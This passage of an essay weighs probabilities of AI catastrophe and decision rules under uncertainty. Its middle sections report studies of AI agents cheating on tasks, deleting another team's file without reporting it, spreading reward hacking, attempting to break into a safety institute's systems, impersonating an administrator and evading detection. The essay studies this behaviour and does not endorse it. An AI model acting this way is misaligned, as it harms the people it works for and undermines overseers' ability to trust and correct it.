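They also suspect that the logarithmic scoring rule encourages high estimates. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong loses infinitely many points, so aiming high seems safer. The rule distorts estimates less than this suggests. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting about 5%, which is also the correct probability given those beliefs.

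### Evidence that fits every theory

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that time won't resolve disagreement about class weights, which makes that disagreement matter more. The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would give roughly the same value from the available evidence. The probability of a giant asteroid strike is canonical, although nobody has seen one, because each new orbit measurement moves all the frameworks towards the same narrow estimate.

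According to the essay, the risk from AI doesn't qualify, because another year without a catastrophe fits every theory. People who expect advanced AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to be safe both predicted that humanity would still be here today. In terms of the earlier example, the evidence is equally likely under both classes, so the weights don't change. The essay says that even a thousand safe years would make no difference.

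Whether that is true depends on when each theory expects the danger. Suppose the species comparison implies a 50% risk every fifty years and the technology comparison implies 1%, both at a constant rate. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower a weight of 0.1 on the species comparison to 0.088, a hundred would lower it to 0.028, and a thousand would reduce it almost to zero. But people who worry about AI mostly expect the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet. Safe years before those systems arrive are no evidence about the risk afterwards, so the essay is right about the theories people actually hold.

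According to the essay, averaging over a large number of theories may not give a stable answer, because frameworks also disagree about which theories are simple, and simpler theories start with more weight. In the essay's formal model, each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so a ten-bit disagreement changes the odds about a thousandfold. The disagreement can't exceed the number of bits needed to translate one framework's concepts into the other's, so people can't defend just any probability. Nobody has measured that limit for real views about AI, so the model shows only that the disagreement could be very large.

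The essay also argues that people can interpret the same event in opposite ways, such as a new AI model finding many unknown security flaws. Someone who thinks AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it would raise their estimate of the risk, while someone who sees a warning that will push governments to act might lower theirs. If much of the evidence is like this, the gap between their estimates fluctuates instead of steadily shrinking.

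A further problem with disempowerment is that it has to be lasting, and no finite stretch of history can prove that humans will never regain control. Any practical test will therefore misclassify some possible futures. The forecasters who met in 2023 dealt with this by setting a limit of a million years for a collapse. Extinction hardly has this problem, because someone could in principle confirm it by finding no survivors.

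### Observations on which the classes differ

The essay's weakest step is generalizing from catastrophe-free years to all evidence. Each year brings much more evidence about AI than the absence of a catastrophe, and the reference classes might lead to different predictions about some of it. The record of technology suggests that AI will spread gradually and that developers will find and fix its faults. The record of displaced species suggests, more loosely, that a capable newcomer will expand quickly and pursue its own ends regardless of what others want.

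A comparison with electric motors gives no sign that AI is changing the economy faster than an ordinary technology would. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, or about three percentage points a year. Electric motors provided about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and a little over half in 1920, a rise of about 2.5 points a year. The measures aren't equivalent, because a firm counts as using AI even if it uses very little.

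They also aren't strong evidence against the species comparison. People could adopt a tool quickly and keep control of it, or adopt AI slowly and eventually lose control. A better measure would be one that Kulveit and colleagues proposed, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If rapid growth in that share were twice as likely under the species comparison, seeing it would raise the forecaster's estimate in the earlier example from 5.9% to 9.9%.

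More recent data come from the security company Gray Swan, which gives AI agents ordinary jobs and records how often they cheat by breaking the rules of the task. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios, and that one agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, all released in November 2026. An earlier Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs.

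Such large differences between models suggest that developers can strongly influence this behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from cybersecurity tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model it analysed tried to cheat at least sometimes, but more capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks training methods matter as well as capability. If greater intelligence alone made AI systems ignore human rules, we would expect the cheating rate to rise with capability.

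In an AISI test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's own systems. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents and found that cheating spreads. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no examples to copy, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

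The cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful attempts. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in only 0.3% of logs from the Cybench hacking benchmark. In Kouremetis's tests, explicit warnings reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four models cheat more. These results include numbers that support the claim that AI is controllable and numbers that support the opposite, much as historical base rates do.

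A deeper problem is that the extinction of the mammoths doesn't imply any particular rate of cheating by AI models. To estimate how likely a 0.8% cheating rate is if AI resembles a new species, a forecaster needs a theory of why humans displaced other animals and whether the same cause would apply to AI. Suppose the forecaster decides that low cheating rates in the best models are 60% likely if AI resembles earlier technologies and 40% likely if it resembles a new species. The estimate then falls from 5.9% to 4.4%. This update uses real data, but it also depends on the 60% and 40% figures, which come from an inside view.

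People could still argue about the direction of the change. A low cheating rate might mean training works, or that models have become better at cheating without getting caught. AISI warns that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect, and the models it tested described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. The February essay describes this kind of opposite reading.

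It doesn't happen with every event, however. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents had taken unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation. The following month, Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) criticized the word "rogue" for making software sound human. Yet Moody still found it worrying that agents in another incident had impersonated a website's administrator. The two accounts disagreed about how to describe the behaviour, but both treated it as a problem.

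The February essay recommends building on such agreement by having rival camps name an event in advance and agree which way it should change their estimates. One example is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources without human help. Suppose this is 80% likely within ten years if AI resembles a new species and 1% likely if it resembles earlier technologies. A forecaster who starts with a 5.9% probability of catastrophe would rise to 45% if the event happened and fall to 2.1% if ten years passed without it. The absence of this event would therefore be informative, unlike a clean record of human survival.

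The sceptical and concerned forecasters discovered in 2023 that good events of this kind are hard to find. An event that did separate the two views might also come too late to be a useful warning.

### Making decisions with a range

A government still has to decide what to do even if forecasters can defend only a range of probabilities. Philosophers and economists who study imprecise probability represent a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities instead of one. For example, someone might treat every value from 1% to 50% as reasonable and refuse to choose among them. Several rules exist for making decisions with such a set, and they sometimes lead to different choices.

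Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a precaution would halve its probability. The precaution is worth 0.5 units if the risk is 1%, and 25 units if the risk is 50%. The table compares a cheap, a moderate and an expensive precaution.

| Cost of the precaution | Worth taking if the risk is above | Best at some probability in the range | Best worst case | Smallest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
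| 0.3 | 0.6% | Take it | Take it | Take it |
| 2 | 4% | Either choice | Take it | Take it |
| 20 | 40% | Either choice | Take it | Don't take it |

The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. It settles the first case, since the cheap precaution is worth taking at every probability from 1% to 50%, but it allows either choice in the other two. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 rule picks the option with the best worst-case expected result. It recommends even the expensive precaution, because the worst case is a 50% risk. The last column follows a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed and the econometrician Charles Manski has applied to public policy. It compares each option with what would have been best and minimizes the largest possible shortfall. This rule recommends against the expensive precaution, because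 the largest shortfall is 19.5 units from taking it and only 5 from not taking it.

The spread in base rates hardly matters for cheap precautions, but it matters a great deal for expensive ones, as does the choice of decision rule. A cautious rule that depends only on the highest estimate can justify drastic action even when that estimate is implausible, so anyone who uses such a rule has to be strict about which reference classes to admit.

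Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. In effect, this lowers the bottom of the range almost to zero, so a precaution against extinction is judged only by its other benefits. Better computer security would meet this standard, but a halt to AI development would not. One reader of their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high. By that standard, leaving AI development unrestricted could fail too.

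Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. Many people share this political principle, but it doesn't follow from uncertainty about the probability. Someone who thinks that exposing others to danger requires at least as much justification as restricting freedom does could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasting and reach the opposite conclusion.

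The table also assumes that the precaution would halve the risk, but nobody knows whether it would. Another reader of the essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the outcome, which a probability of doom doesn't measure. For asteroids, one can estimate the risk without any human response and then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. For AI, it is unclear what "no precautions" would mean, because companies already work on making it reliable to satisfy customers. Historical base rates can't help much here, because they come from cases like the extinction of mammoths, which took no precautions.

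Imprecise probabilities have their own problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. If a forecaster allows every weight from 0 to 1 on the species class, no amount of evidence will narrow the estimate from its full range of 1% to 50%, because evidence can't change a weight of 0 or 1. The forecaster has to exclude those extremes before the range can narrow. With weights from 0.1 to 0.5, evidence that is 100 times as likely under the species comparison narrows the range from 5.9–25.5% to 46.0–49.5%.

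The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that a rational person needs exact probabilities. In his example, one bet loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and a second loses $10 if the claim is false and wins $15 if it is true. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But a permissive rule such as Levi's would allow someone whose probability for the claim spans 10% to 80% to reject each bet when it came up. Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that a person can plan ahead and consider the bets together. Similarly, a government that judges each AI precaution separately might reject a combination worth having.

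Some analysts avoid the problem by working out what would be best at each level of risk. According to the February essay, Bostrom does this in a recent paper on when to build superintelligence, using probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 99%. Readers can then see which decisions depend on the probability. In the example above, people who put the risk at 5% and people who put it at 35% would make the same choice about all three precautions.

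How soon better evidence will arrive also matters. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how officials use uncertain estimates, argue that a decision maker should know both how likely an event is and how much new information might change that estimate. A government that expects a decisive test within a year has a reason to delay an expensive precaution, provided it can still act afterwards. It could also commit now to restrictions that would take effect if an agreed warning sign appeared. People who weight the reference classes very differently could accept this commitment, since those who consider the warning sign unlikely would not expect the restrictions to take effect. The commitment would fail if AI became dangerous without showing the sign first, or too soon afterwards for anyone to respond.
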